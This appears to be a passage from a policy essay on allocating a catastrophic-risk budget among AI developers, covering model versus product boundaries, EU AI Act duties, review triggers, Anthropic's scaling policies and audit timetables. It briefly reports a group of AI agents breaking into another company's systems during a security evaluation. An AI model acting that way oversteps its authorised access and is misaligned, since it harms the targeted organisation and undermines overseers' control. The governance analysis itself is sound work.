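A reader could also accept these measurements but doubt that they matter for a catastrophe. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have closed-ended rules and goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world. Remembering how a puzzle works does not teach a model to make a weapon. Many enhancements are also narrow. A calculator helps a model with arithmetic and little else, and the best harnesses in *AI4AI at Test-Time* succeeded partly because of regularities in the benchmark.

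This is a good reason not to triple A's risk estimate just because a puzzle score has tripled, but such gains shouldn't be ignored, because some enhancements directly improve a dangerous skill. Davidson and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which researchers connected GPT-4 to the web and to laboratory robots. The system could plan chemical experiments and synthesise several substances. Better memory helps with long tasks in general, including cyberattacks that take many steps.

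The hacking results from McFadyen and colleagues are stronger evidence than any puzzle score because they measure a skill an attacker would need. But like any measure of capability, they don't give the probability of a successful attack.

If the catastrophe in the example were a cyberattack, the authority could have evaluators repeat the hacking tests whenever a new technique raised scores elsewhere. An unchanged result would be some evidence that A's estimate of 2 still held. If the model completed many more of the exercises, the authority would have reason to raise the estimate, even though A had not changed the model's weights.

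## Where the model ends and the product begins

Evaluators who run hacking tests on A's model have to put it in some harness, with certain tools and a limit on computation, and their result describes that combination. Attackers will find the same model in other combinations, such as a chatbot or a programming tool, and some of those belong to companies other than A. Before the authority can decide whose share the risk counts towards, it has to separate five things that people often call "the model":

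| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained weights and the code that runs them | The files A stores after training |
| Harness | Software that gives the model tools, memory or repeated attempts | A program that lets the model run commands and retry failed steps |
| AI system | One or more models with their harness, safeguards and user interface | A coding agent |
| Product | An AI system that a company offers under a name and terms of use | The coding agent A sells by subscription |
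| Deployment | A system in actual use, by particular people with particular permissions | That agent on a bank's network, with access to its servers |

A test score describes only a model in a harness, but a risk estimate has to describe deployments, because only a deployment has users who might attempt an attack. A's 2 units are therefore a total for everywhere people use A's models, even if the authority records the figure under one model's name. Weights that nobody is running add risk mainly because someone might steal them.

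### Risks counted twice and risks counted by nobody

Railway suppliers have to state where their equipment ends because each supplier's share of the risk covers only what lies inside that boundary. Suppose a railway using ETCS moved a function, such as measuring the train's position, from the train to the track. The on-board supplier would still hold the share of risk for that function, even though the trackside supplier now performed it. Both suppliers would need new shares even if the total risk stayed the same. An AI company can move a function in this way with a software update.

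Suppose A's model runs in A's chat service, in A's coding agent and in a product from another company, X. The chat service only returns text, so a person has to carry out any attack. The coding agent has network access and can carry out some of the steps itself. X has connected the model to its own tools, and A may not know what they do. For illustration, say the estimated risk is 0.4 units for the chat service, 1 for the coding agent and 0.6 for X's product, which adds up to A's 2 units.

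| How the authority counts | A | X | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every use of A's model counts towards A | 2 | none | 2 |
| Each company counts its own products | 1.4 | 0.6 | 2 |
| A counts every use, and X counts its product too | 2 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| A counts only its own products, and X is not on the list | 1.4 | none | 1.4 |

The total is right if every use counts towards the model's developer, or if each company counts its own products. If the companies follow different rules, X's product may be counted twice or not at all. Counting it twice wastes 0.6 units that the authority could have given to someone else. Missing it is worse, because nobody then has to keep its risk from growing. If that risk reached 3 units while A, B and C filled their shares, the real total would be 12.

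Counting every use towards A is practical because the authority can deal with three developers instead of every company that builds on their models. If A runs the model on its own servers, it can also cut X off. But X chooses the tools and knows its customers, so A would need information from X to make a decent estimate.

### Two names for one set of weights

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as "two configurations" of one model. Fable's extra safeguards block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. According to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), Mythos has looser safeguards for approved work in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

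In an invented example, a model like this carries 1 unit of risk for every 100,000 users without the extra safeguards, and the safeguards remove 99 per cent of that risk. Ten million users of the restricted version then carry 1 unit, and 10,000 users of the less restricted version carry 0.1. If the developer gave the less restricted version to another 90,000 people, its total risk would rise from 1.1 units to 2 without any change to the weights. (This assumes that approved users are as dangerous as anyone else, which is probably too pessimistic.)

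One estimate for the weights would hide this difference, but separate shares for the two versions would make it hard to count the risk of theft correctly. A thief who copied the weights could use them without either version's safeguards. The authority would count this risk twice if the estimates for both versions included it, and miss it if neither did. It would be better to give the developer one share, with an estimate for each version and another for theft.

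A single product can also contain more than one model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes how Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, passes some risky requests to the less capable Opus 4.8. If Fable and Opus had separate shares, the authority would need a rule for which share such an answer counts towards. Anthropic also revised the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to record that a safeguard on the development of frontier AI triggers a similar switch to an Opus model. Which model answers which requests can therefore change while the product keeps its name. When Anthropic retires that Opus model, it will have to send those requests elsewhere, and the estimate for Fable will need to be reviewed.

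### A product that changes owner or supplier

Cursor is a programming tool that gives its users a choice of AI models, including OpenAI's. The journalists Shah and Kalia reported that SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, agreed in June 2026 to buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion and completed the purchase in August. On 28 August, OpenAI gave notice that it intended to end its contract with Cursor. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI proposed to cut off Cursor's access on 12 November and said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service.

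Cursor users would have had another model available without leaving the product. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) notes that Cursor and SpaceX's AI unit had released Grok 4.5 together in July, and that every Cursor plan included it.

The cutoff never happened. According to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, OpenAI extended access on 12 November without naming a new cutoff date, and SpaceX replaced the Cursor brand with Grok Build on 30 November. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the companies then reached a new agreement, announced on 2 December, that keeps OpenAI's models in the product and adds the more capable Astra.

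If an authority had given Cursor its own risk share in January, there would have been no holder of that name by December. The product survived, but it had a different owner and used different models, so the January estimate would have described very little of it.

Giving the share to the model's supplier avoids that problem but creates a smaller one. Suppose a programming tool accounts for 0.5 of A's 2 units, and all its users switch to B's model. If B's safeguards are as good as A's, A's risk falls to 1.5 and B's rises from 1.5 to 2. The total stays at 4.5, but B's margin shrinks from 2 to 1.5 even though B has released nothing new. If B's safeguards let through twice as many harmful requests, the same users add 1 unit to B's risk and the total rises to 5.

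The handover date matters too. If A stopped counting the tool when it gave notice on 28 August, and B started on 12 November, nobody would count it for 76 days. If A then extended access, as OpenAI did, its share of the tool's use would remain uncounted. Even a real cutoff might have been incomplete, because the August plan would still have let developers use supported OpenAI models in Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts, according to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026). The authority would do better to track the requests each model handles than to rely on contract dates.

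Contracts still matter because they determine what each company can control. OpenAI typically uses custom contracts with large partners to enforce its terms and make sure products are safe at scale. Its contract with Cursor also let it cancel for a limited period after a change of owner. The December agreement includes stronger protections for how people use the models and their outputs, but Clubic points out that almost nothing is known about these protections. An outsider can't tell from this which company has agreed to control which part of the risk.

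### Models that are dangerous together

The example with A, B and C assumes that any developer could cause the catastrophe alone, so their risks add. But some risks arise only when several models work together. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, imagine a developer with one highly capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has some of that knowledge. The pair may be unsafe even if each model is fairly safe alone.

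Suppose an attack has two steps, and the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable agent alone | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Weaker model alone | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Agent does step 1, weaker model does step 2 | 90% | 50% | 45% |

The combination's probability of success is 50 times that of the capable agent alone, and about 32 times the sum of the two models' separate probabilities. Adding the risks of several holders is still cautious, but only if someone has listed the combination as a separate way for the catastrophe to happen. If the agent belongs to company A and the weaker model to company B, each company could test its own model thoroughly and still miss the combined risk.

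Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a system of dozens or hundreds of small models is really less dangerous than one large model just because each took less computation to train. A test of one copy of a model may also reveal little about what many copies do when they can divide up work and exchange messages. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a security evaluation.

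The company that connects the models is the obvious one to assess the arrangement because it knows the most about it. But that company may be a small customer of A and B with no risk share.

### Model duties and system duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act has separate duties for models and for AI systems. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission will apply the rules on models, although only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. A company that builds its own model into its own system has both sets of duties. If one company supplies its model to another, the supplier keeps the duties for the model, and the other company has any that apply to the system. Overlapping duties do little harm, since two companies can both work to reduce the same risk, but overlapping risk shares would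 distort the total by counting the same risk twice.

The Commission defines a model broadly. A model's life begins with its large pre-training run, the main training that builds its general abilities. Anything the same provider later develops from that run counts as the same model, both before and after release. The Commission chose this approach because techniques such as merging the weights of several models make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins.

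Under this definition, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 would count as one model, along with any later versions the developer built from the same training run. A risk share assigned to that model would therefore last through many updates. The risk estimate would need revising sooner, so the Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess the risks throughout each model's life.

A single sentence in a licence can also change who is legally responsible, even if the weights and the product stay the same. If A supplies its model to X outside the EU, and X sells a product containing it in the EU, A is normally the provider of that model. But if A has clearly ruled out distribution and use in the EU, X becomes the provider and takes on the legal duties.

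The safety chapter of the EU code of practice covers the most advanced models but not AI systems. In recital (b), however, companies that sign the code recognise that their risk assessments should include the system's architecture, other software around the model and the computing power available when people use it, as far as these are reasonably foreseeable. Samwald and colleagues add in recital (e) that cooperation with licensees and companies that build on or modify the model is important and may involve agreements to share information.

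Under the code, the legal duty stays with the model's developer, who must also consider more than the model itself. This suits a risk budget quite well, since A could not leave X's product out of its estimate just because X built it. The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" limits what A must consider. A would have to think about ordinary coding agents, but it might have no reason to expect an unusual harness that X had kept secret.

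### A harness that trains nothing

X can take over some of the duties for A's model if it modifies the model. The European Commission considers X the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, it compares the computation for the modification with the computation for the original training:

compute for the modification ÷ compute for the original training > 1/3

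The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional. Fine-tuning that uses 1 per cent of the original training compute, for instance, is more than 30 times too small to qualify.

If X neither knows nor can estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold for the most advanced models is instead a third of 10²⁵ operations, because the Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations have high-impact capabilities. If A trained its model with 10²⁷ operations, this threshold is a hundred times lower than the one that would apply if X knew that figure. By keeping its training compute secret, A could therefore make X a provider after a much smaller change.

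Suppose X builds only a harness. X does no training, so the result of the test is zero, even if the harness makes as much difference as the one that raised Astra's puzzle score from 62.7 to 98.6 per cent. The test is only indicative, so X could still fall under the broader standard of a significant change. But that standard concerns changes to the model, and the Commission treats building a model into a system as a separate activity. The more natural reading is that A remains the model's provider and X provides a system.

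Whether computation counts as training can depend on how its output is used. Suppose X's harness generates 100 answers to each problem and shows the customer the best ten. None of that computation counts as training. If X instead keeps the ten answers private and trains the model on them, the computation for all 100 counts, including the 90 it threw away.

The Commission set the one-third threshold because a model's original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. The same could be true of an unusual harness, which a measure of training compute can't capture. If A could not have foreseen X's harness, A's first assessment may properly leave it out, and X has no duty to assess the model. The risk stays uncounted at the model level until A learns about the harness and updates its assessment. The Commission expects to revise its approach if technology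 and the market change, and it could fix this gap by adding a test based on measured capability, though that would be harder to apply than a ratio.

### Giving shares to whole developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these questions by regulating the companies that develop the most powerful AI. They consider the model a "leaky abstraction" for the risk, because danger also depends on other software, computing power and how a company runs its business. They suggest, as an example, covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced general-purpose AI.

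A hosted AI model is closer to a bank's financial product than to a medicine, because its developer keeps running it and can change its safeguards at any time. A failure in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does. American law therefore regulates many financial services through the company and medicines through the individual product.

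Under such a law, they write, "nothing of legal significance turns on drawing the boundaries between different models". Their proposal concerns only which companies a law should cover, but the reasoning also applies fairly easily to dividing a risk budget, and it supports choosing A, B and C as holders.

| Change | Does a share for the whole developer cope with it? |
|---|---|
| A replaces a model or offers it under two names | Yes |
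| A moves a function from a model to its own harness | Yes |
| Two of A's models are dangerous together | Yes, if A assesses them together |
| X builds a product on a model that A hosts | Only if X's use counts towards A |
| A buys another AI company | No, because the list of holders changes |
| A publishes its weights | No, because A loses control of the copies |
| Someone combines A's model with B's | No, because neither developer sees the whole arrangement |

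A share for the whole developer also covers dangers that have little to do with any particular model. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention an employee who sabotages safety systems and a foreign government that steals a valuable training method.

One objection is that a company could split itself up to escape the rules. Three subsidiaries that each spent $900 million a year would all stay below the $1 billion limit, although together they spent $2.7 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with such tricks, for example by treating banks under common control as one group. They also expect so few companies to develop frontier AI that an attempt would be obvious. They seem right about deliberate evasion, but a genuine acquisition is harder to handle because the authority has to decide what happens to both companies' risk shares, and a product like Cursor may bring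 a rival's models with it.

The more serious objection is that dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. They think strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and they doubt such limits would work without close international coordination. They favour investing heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient, which would reduce the harm from an attack no matter whose model was used.

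Published weights raise this problem even for a company at the frontier. If every copy counts towards A's share, A can exceed its share because of what strangers do with the model, and it has no way to bring the risk back down. If the copies count towards nobody's share, the total is too low. The authority could instead set aside part of the budget for the copies, much as American water regulators set aside a share for diffuse pollution from farmland. The total would then include them, but B and C would have smaller shares because of A's decision to publish, unless the authority took the whole amount out of A's share.

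For everything else, the authority could count each deployment once, towards the developer that can stop it. X's product then counts towards A while A hosts the model, and each request from a programming tool counts towards the developer whose model answers it. Fable and Mythos both count towards Anthropic. The rule gives no clear answer when someone combines A's model with B's, because either developer could stop the combined system by withdrawing its model. The authority would have to choose one of them, and that developer would need to know what the other's model was doing.

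## When a review of shares would fall due

Once the authority has decided whose share each deployment counts towards, it still needs a rule for when to estimate the risks again. It could schedule new estimates in advance, for example every January. It could also define triggers, which are events or measurements that make a new estimate due before the next scheduled one.

### Dates and triggers

With a fixed date, an assessment doesn't depend on anyone noticing a change or admitting to one. It is due in January whether or not A believes its risk has grown. The drawback is that if something happens at a random point in a yearly cycle, the next assessment is six months away on average and may be as many as twelve.

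Triggers can shorten the wait, but each depends on someone noticing the event. Training compute is the easiest to notice, because a developer plans a training run in advance and can schedule the review before the model exists. But a compute trigger would miss gains from a better harness. Measured capability is more closely related to risk, but somebody has to test whether a model has reached the trigger. If A runs that test every three months, the trigger can be up to three months late.

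A developer knows when it gives its own products new tools or opens them to more people, but it doesn't always know when another company does so. Incidents are strong evidence that a risk estimate was too low. Since the authority wants to prevent the catastrophe, it would have to learn from smaller incidents and near misses. New knowledge can also require a review when the system hasn't changed, for example if evaluators discover a technique that was already available to users.

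### How often is often enough?

Suppose evaluators measure A's risk on 1 January and find it within its share. They measure it again T months later. They need a further a months to complete the assessment, and A then needs b months to reduce its risk, perhaps by strengthening safeguards or withdrawing a product. A's risk may keep growing throughout, so the whole cycle has to fit within L, the share's lifetime at the January measurement:

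T + a + b < L

If all developers follow one review schedule, the shortest lifetime sets the interval between reviews. That lifetime may not belong to the developer with the smallest margin, because a larger margin can run out sooner if that developer's risk grows much faster.

This example assumes that assessment and action take a month each, so an annual review needs a lifetime of more than 14 months. A starts with a risk of 2 and a share of 4. If its risk doubles every four months, it fills its share by the start of May. The evaluators find a risk of 16 the following January, and by the time A has acted, at the end of February, its risk is about 23. By then A has been over its share for ten months, and its risk alone has exceeded the whole budget of 10 since October.

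C starts with a risk of 1 and a share of 2. If its risk doubles only every 24 months, an annual review can be enough for the first year, because C's risk is about 1.5 after 14 months. But in January the evaluators find a risk of 1.41, which leaves 12 months before C fills its share, and another annual cycle takes 14. The next measurement therefore has to come within ten months, unless C reduces its risk first. An authority that keeps the same interval every year assumes that each review restores the margin.

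Rearranging the condition gives the margin that each interval requires, where D is the doubling time:

margin > 2^((T + a + b)/D)

| Time between measurements | Margin needed if risk doubles every 12 months | Every 7 months | Every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2.2 | 4.0 | 11.3 |
| 6 months | 1.6 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

At the fastest growth rate, moving from annual to half-yearly reviews reduces the necessary margin from about 11 to 4. Shortening the interval further helps less, because assessment and action take two months no matter how often the evaluators measure. Even with constant measurement, the developer would need a margin of 1.4.

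The condition assumes smooth growth. If a new harness raises A's risk from 2 to 5 overnight, no review interval can prevent the breach. The authority can only limit how long the breach lasts, which is the time until someone notices it plus the two months for assessment and action. If A makes the change itself, the assessment can come before the change.

### The EU code's timetable

The EU code, in the text by Samwald and colleagues, uses both dates and triggers. A developer runs "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points that it chooses and justifies. These evaluations may be automated and need not meet the code's full testing standards. The triggers can be based on time, training compute, stage of development, user access, the compute available for answering, or what the model can access, such as new tools. Depending on the results, the developer may have to look more closely or repeat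 the full assessment.

The developer also sends the AI Office a report on each model that explains why the model's risks are acceptable and lists foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The developer must update the report if something materially undermines the justification, such as one of the listed conditions occurring, a material change in the model's abilities or how people use it, or better evaluation methods. Incidents and near misses can also require an update, even if they involve only a similar model.

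The code requires the update before release if the change to the model is deliberate. For anything else, it asks for an update "within a reasonable amount of time". An authority would have to choose a number to use that phrase in the timing condition.

A developer must also send an updated report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market, with three exceptions. It can skip the update if it will release a more capable model within a month, if the model counts as similarly safe to or safer than a reference model for every risk, or if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances (roughly, the tools and resources available to it) have not changed since the last report. The last exception has no condition about the number of users, so a developer could argue that it applies even if use has grown tenfold. Such growth might still make an update due as a material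 change in use, but only if the developer decides that the change is material.

An older model may drop out of the six-monthly schedule when better releases mean it is no longer among its developer's most capable models, even if millions of people still use it. Of the 16 models that Anthropic had active at the start of December, probably only a few would need a report by a fixed date.

The code's annual check covers the developer's framework, its overall rules for managing these risks. At least every 12 months after releasing a model, and sooner if there is reason to think the framework is inadequate, the developer assesses whether the rules are suitable and whether it has followed them. It has to consider how it expects to develop and release models over the next 12 months. A year is a plausible interval for reviewing procedures, but the earlier example shows that it can be far too long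 for a risk estimate.

The provision on forecasts may be the most useful one for setting review dates. Developers divide each type of risk into tiers, mainly by capability, and estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier they have reached. They can give a range or a probability distribution, and may take account of forecasts made with other developers. Suppose A expects to reach its next tier in 5 to 11 months, and assessment and action take two months. The authority should then schedule the next measurement within three months, so that both can be finished by month five. It should plan for the early end of the range because Cotra's forecast for AI time horizons looked much too low within two months.

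Incident reports have the shortest deadlines. After learning that its model was involved, a developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. These deadlines are for an initial report, and a new risk estimate would take longer.

### How Anthropic changed its schedule

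Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for evaluations every three months. Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one round three days late, and that some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step. Anthropic extended the interval to six months in October 2024 to avoid rushed work.

Under the timing condition, a longer interval between measurements could be safer. Measuring every three months instead of six gains three months. But if rushed tests detect only half of the real risk, the share runs out one doubling time earlier than estimated. If the risk doubles every four months, rushing loses four months, which is more than the three it gains.

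Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) introduced a new rule that required a full assessment once a model became "notably more capable" than the last one to receive it. Either of two conditions was enough. The first was an improvement on risk-related tests equivalent to at least four times the training compute, which Anthropic called a fourfold increase in Effective Compute. The second was six months' worth of new fine-tuning and elicitation techniques, which Anthropic counted by time because it had no good way to measure their effect. It aimed to finish the assessment within about a month.

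Anthropic compared each model with the last one it had fully assessed, so small improvements could not add up unnoticed. But if a harness improved a model as much as a twentyfold increase in training compute would, Anthropic might still have waited six months to do a full assessment, unless the officer responsible for the policy called for one earlier.

A fourfold increase is also a large gap between assessments. If risk rose in proportion to Effective Compute, it could double twice before reaching the trigger, while A's margin of 2 allows only one doubling. The policy partly addressed this by letting the officer limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase if a model was just below a capability threshold, until stronger safeguards were ready. The same approach would work for a risk share, with earlier reviews for developers that have less margin left.

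Anthropic replaced this system in February 2026 and committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July requires each report to cover all of the company's publicly available models and some internal ones, and to assess overall risk. Of the rules examined here, this one comes closest to the company-wide estimate that a share for a whole developer would need.

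Between Risk Reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any whose main catastrophic risks it has analysed in public. It also publishes one within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

A report may describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the report published on 14 August 2026 covered the period to 15 July. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that this period ended before the release of Opus 5, which had been on sale for three weeks when the report appeared. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that such a lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

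With six months between reports, the latest one can describe a situation seven months old by the time the next one appears. If risk doubled every four months, it would have more than tripled by then. The extra analyses reduce this problem, but only for models that Anthropic judges to be significantly more capable or risky.

The August report also disclosed that Anthropic had run 133 million exchanges with contractors without its bioweapon filters over eleven months. A half-yearly review would have fallen due at least once in that time. More frequent reviews therefore won't reveal a lapse like this unless the reviewers check that the safeguards are switched on.

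### A different timetable for each check

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose matching each check to how quickly its subject changes. They warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Independent auditors would periodically examine in depth slower-moving matters such as governance and safety culture. A new release or serious incident would trigger an extra review. Automated tools would continuously monitor the fastest changes, such as shifts in how a model responds to other programs and drift in its settings.

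Each finding would list its assumptions and lapse automatically if an important one stopped being true. For example, a finding that assumes A's model cannot send email would lapse on the day A gave the model an email account, even if A thought the change harmless. But under the EU code, A would first have to conclude that the change materially undermined its justification. The authority could attach similar conditions to A's estimate of 2, such as a list of models, a maximum number of users and a minimum rate at which safeguards block harmful requests.

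It is hard to decide what to do after a finding lapses. If every release invalidated the whole audit, and a new audit took four weeks, a company that released models as often as Anthropic would hardly ever have a valid one. The assumptions would have to be specific enough that a minor release invalidated only the part of the audit it affected. The authority would also need an interim figure for A's risk, because it could no longer rely on the old estimate.

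Brundage and colleagues call their plan deliberately ambitious. They define four levels of assurance and consider the top two infeasible for now. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on information from the company, so A might have to report the change that ended its clean finding.

### An update, a harness and a price cut

Suppose three things happen in the example. A releases an update every month, and each one adds 5 per cent to its risk. X builds a harness that makes A's model much better at hacking. A also cuts its prices by 80 per cent without changing the model.

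The price cut could matter as much as a better model. An attacker with a fixed budget can now afford five times as many attempts. If the attempts are independent, that raises a 2 per cent chance of at least one success to almost 10 per cent.

| Rule | Is a review due after the monthly updates? | After X's new harness? | After the price cut? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed annual date | Within 12 months | Within 12 months | Within 12 months |
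| EU code: lighter evaluations | If A's triggers include time or stage of development | If A learns of it and its triggers include new tools | If A's triggers include user access or available computation |
| EU code: update after a material change | Before release, if A considers the update material | After A learns of it, if the effect is material | If use changes materially |
| EU code: six-monthly report | Within six months, unless an exception applies | Within six months, if A knows of it | Perhaps not, since an exception ignores use |
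| Anthropic, 2025 | Within about six months | Within about six months | Not because of the price |
| Anthropic, 2026 | At the next Risk Report | At the next Risk Report | At the next Risk Report |
| Brundage and colleagues | On release | When monitoring detects it or an assumption fails | When an assumption about use fails |

Even when a review is due, it may cover too little. A review on a fixed date can produce a new estimate for X's harness only if the evaluators know the harness exists. The EU code suggests that developers monitor software repositories and public forums. This could reveal a published harness but not a private one, which might stay unknown to evaluators until someone uses it in an attack.

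Anthropic's 2025 rule was about capability, which a price cut doesn't change. At most, evaluators might have considered the new price at the next full assessment, when deciding what resources a realistic attacker would have.

This gap should be easy to close, because A sets its own prices and knows about a cut in advance. The EU code requires a prior assessment only for certain deliberate changes to the model, which do not include price cuts. The authority could also require one before large price cuts, and add a trigger based on the number of requests, which A already counts to bill its customers. If risk rises in proportion to requests, a trigger at twice the original number would be too late for a developer with a margin of 2. A trigger at a 40 per cent increase would leave about two months for assessment and action, even if risk were doubling every four months.

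### Separate reviews and a shared total

Each review under these rules covers one developer's risks, and none of the rules moves a share from one developer to another. Under the EU code, an incident at B can make a new report on A due if their models are similar, but neither developer has a share to adjust.

Anthropic argues in its policy that the combined risk from all developers is what matters to society. In some circumstances, the company would delay its own work if it had a significant lead, or match competitors' precautions if those were strong. But the policy sets no limit on total risk that could be divided among developers, so Anthropic can't use it to work out how much risk it may add once a competitor's risk is counted.

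Separate timetables also make a total hard to calculate. Suppose the authority adds a January estimate of 2 for A, a March estimate of 1.5 for B and a May estimate of 1 for C. The sum is 4.5, as in the original example. But if all three risks double every four months, A's has reached 4 by May and B's about 2.1, so the real total is about 7.1. The authority would have to adjust all three estimates to the same date before it changed anyone's share.

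## Recalculating and reassigning the shares

Bringing the estimates to a common date is only part of the work. To reassign the shares, the authority would take six steps:

1. List every holder, with the models, versions and products that count towards its share on a chosen date.
2. Estimate each holder's risk on that date, using the same method for everyone.
3. Record what has changed since the first shares, including changes to the method.
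4. Apply a rule for dividing the budget.
5. Put the result to someone with the power to reduce a share.
6. Give the holders a fixed time to adjust.

The record has to go back to the first shares, so that slow growth can't go unnoticed. It also has to separate real growth in A's risk from corrections to the January estimate, since the authority may want to treat them differently.

Small changes to a developer's share could be made within a pre-approved range, as with medical software, but a substantial cut needs a decision by the authority because few developers would volunteer for one. The authority can raise one developer's share in a day, while a developer whose share is cut may need months to reduce its risk. Reductions therefore have to take effect before the increases that depend on them, or total risk may exceed the budget in the meantime.

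### Rerunning the risk estimates

The second step is the hardest, since no established method turns test scores into a probability of catastrophe. Murray and colleagues proposed one way to estimate risk in December 2025, and a companion study, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to cyberattacks. The method has six steps of its own:

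| Step | In the cyber study |
|---|---|
| Choose scenarios | Nine types of attack that represent the wider field |
| Break each scenario into parts | Number of attackers, attempts per year, chance of success at each stage, damage |
| Estimate the risk without AI | Past cases and threat intelligence, with a specialist's review |
| Choose indicators of AI capability | Two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench |
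| Estimate how AI changes each part | Human experts for one scenario, AI models in the role of experts for all nine |
| Combine the estimates | Repeated random draws from the experts' ranges, which give a spread of yearly losses |

The fifth step is the most important. An expert assumes that a particular hacking task is the hardest one a model can solve, then estimates how likely it is that a criminal group with full access to the model could write a certain kind of malware. The expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again.

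Expert judgement performed well in one small check, in which Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a reviewer and he objected to all three. But in the cyber study, one expert estimated a risk with AI at a third of its level without AI, apparently because the expert had ignored the starting value.

The human panel covered only ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and then revise them. The AI stand-ins were much faster, and their probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, their estimates were up to 70 per cent lower. The method multiplies these quantities, so if the estimates for attackers, attempts and damage were all 70 per cent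 lower, the resulting risk would be 37 times lower. An authority that used people to assess A and AI models to assess B could therefore find a large difference between two identical companies.

The authority could rerun this process faster if it didn't have to repeat every step. The experts' answers form a map from test scores to risk, so if A releases a better model, evaluators can run the hacking tasks and look up the risk for the new score, which might take days. This stops working once models can solve the hardest task on the map, because every developer then gets the same figure, however much their models differ.

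Making a new map for one scenario takes the experts up to a month of part-time work, or possibly longer, since the cyber study mentions "weeks or months". One panel working through nine scenarios in sequence could need nine months. Nine panels working in parallel would need 81 experts, and at the cyber study's acceptance rate the authority would have to invite nearly 390. The authority could realistically look up new scores at each review and redraw the map perhaps once a year, or sooner if attackers or defenders changed their methods.

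Even a current map would not give A's risk directly. The cyber study estimated losses if attackers had unrestricted access to a model of a given ability. Its estimates do not account for A's safeguards or divide the harm between A and B when attackers could use either company's model. The authority would have to make both adjustments, perhaps using the number of harmful requests that each model answers.

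The results also leave out much of the risk that a catastrophic risk budget is meant to cover. Murray and colleagues do not estimate total risk, and they expect their method to underestimate it where rare events cause most of the harm. In the cyber study, they advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now. An authority might reasonably use such estimates to notice that A's risk had more than doubled, but not to decide whether it was 4 or 4.5.

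### Ten units and four developers

The rules for dividing the budget are easier to compare if we assume the estimates are correct. At the review in the example, A's risk is 5, B's is 2 and C's is 2. A newcomer, D, has a risk of 1. The total is exactly 10, so the developers are within the budget. But A is one unit over its share, B is one unit under, C has used all of its share, and D has no share.

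| Rule | A | B | C | D | Reserve | Total risk once everyone complies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares before the review | 4 | 3 | 2 | none | 1 | |
| Follow current risk | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Hold A to 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Let A buy a unit from B | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Cut everyone's current risk by 10 per cent | 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 9 |

Following current risk is the easiest rule to adopt because nobody has to change anything. A gains a unit after breaking its limit, and B loses one after staying below its own. A formula from finance in *Quantified Risk Budgeting*, called Euler allocation, leads to the same result here. It assigns each source its contribution to the total:

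contribution = size of the source × increase in total risk per unit of extra size

When risks simply add, each developer's contribution is its own risk, so the formula gives 5, 2, 2 and 1. This is a good way to find out where the risk comes from, but it doesn't justify letting A keep causing half of it.

If the authority holds A to 4, A has to cut its risk by a fifth. B keeps its spare unit. D gets the whole reserve simply because it arrived, which leaves nothing for the next newcomer.

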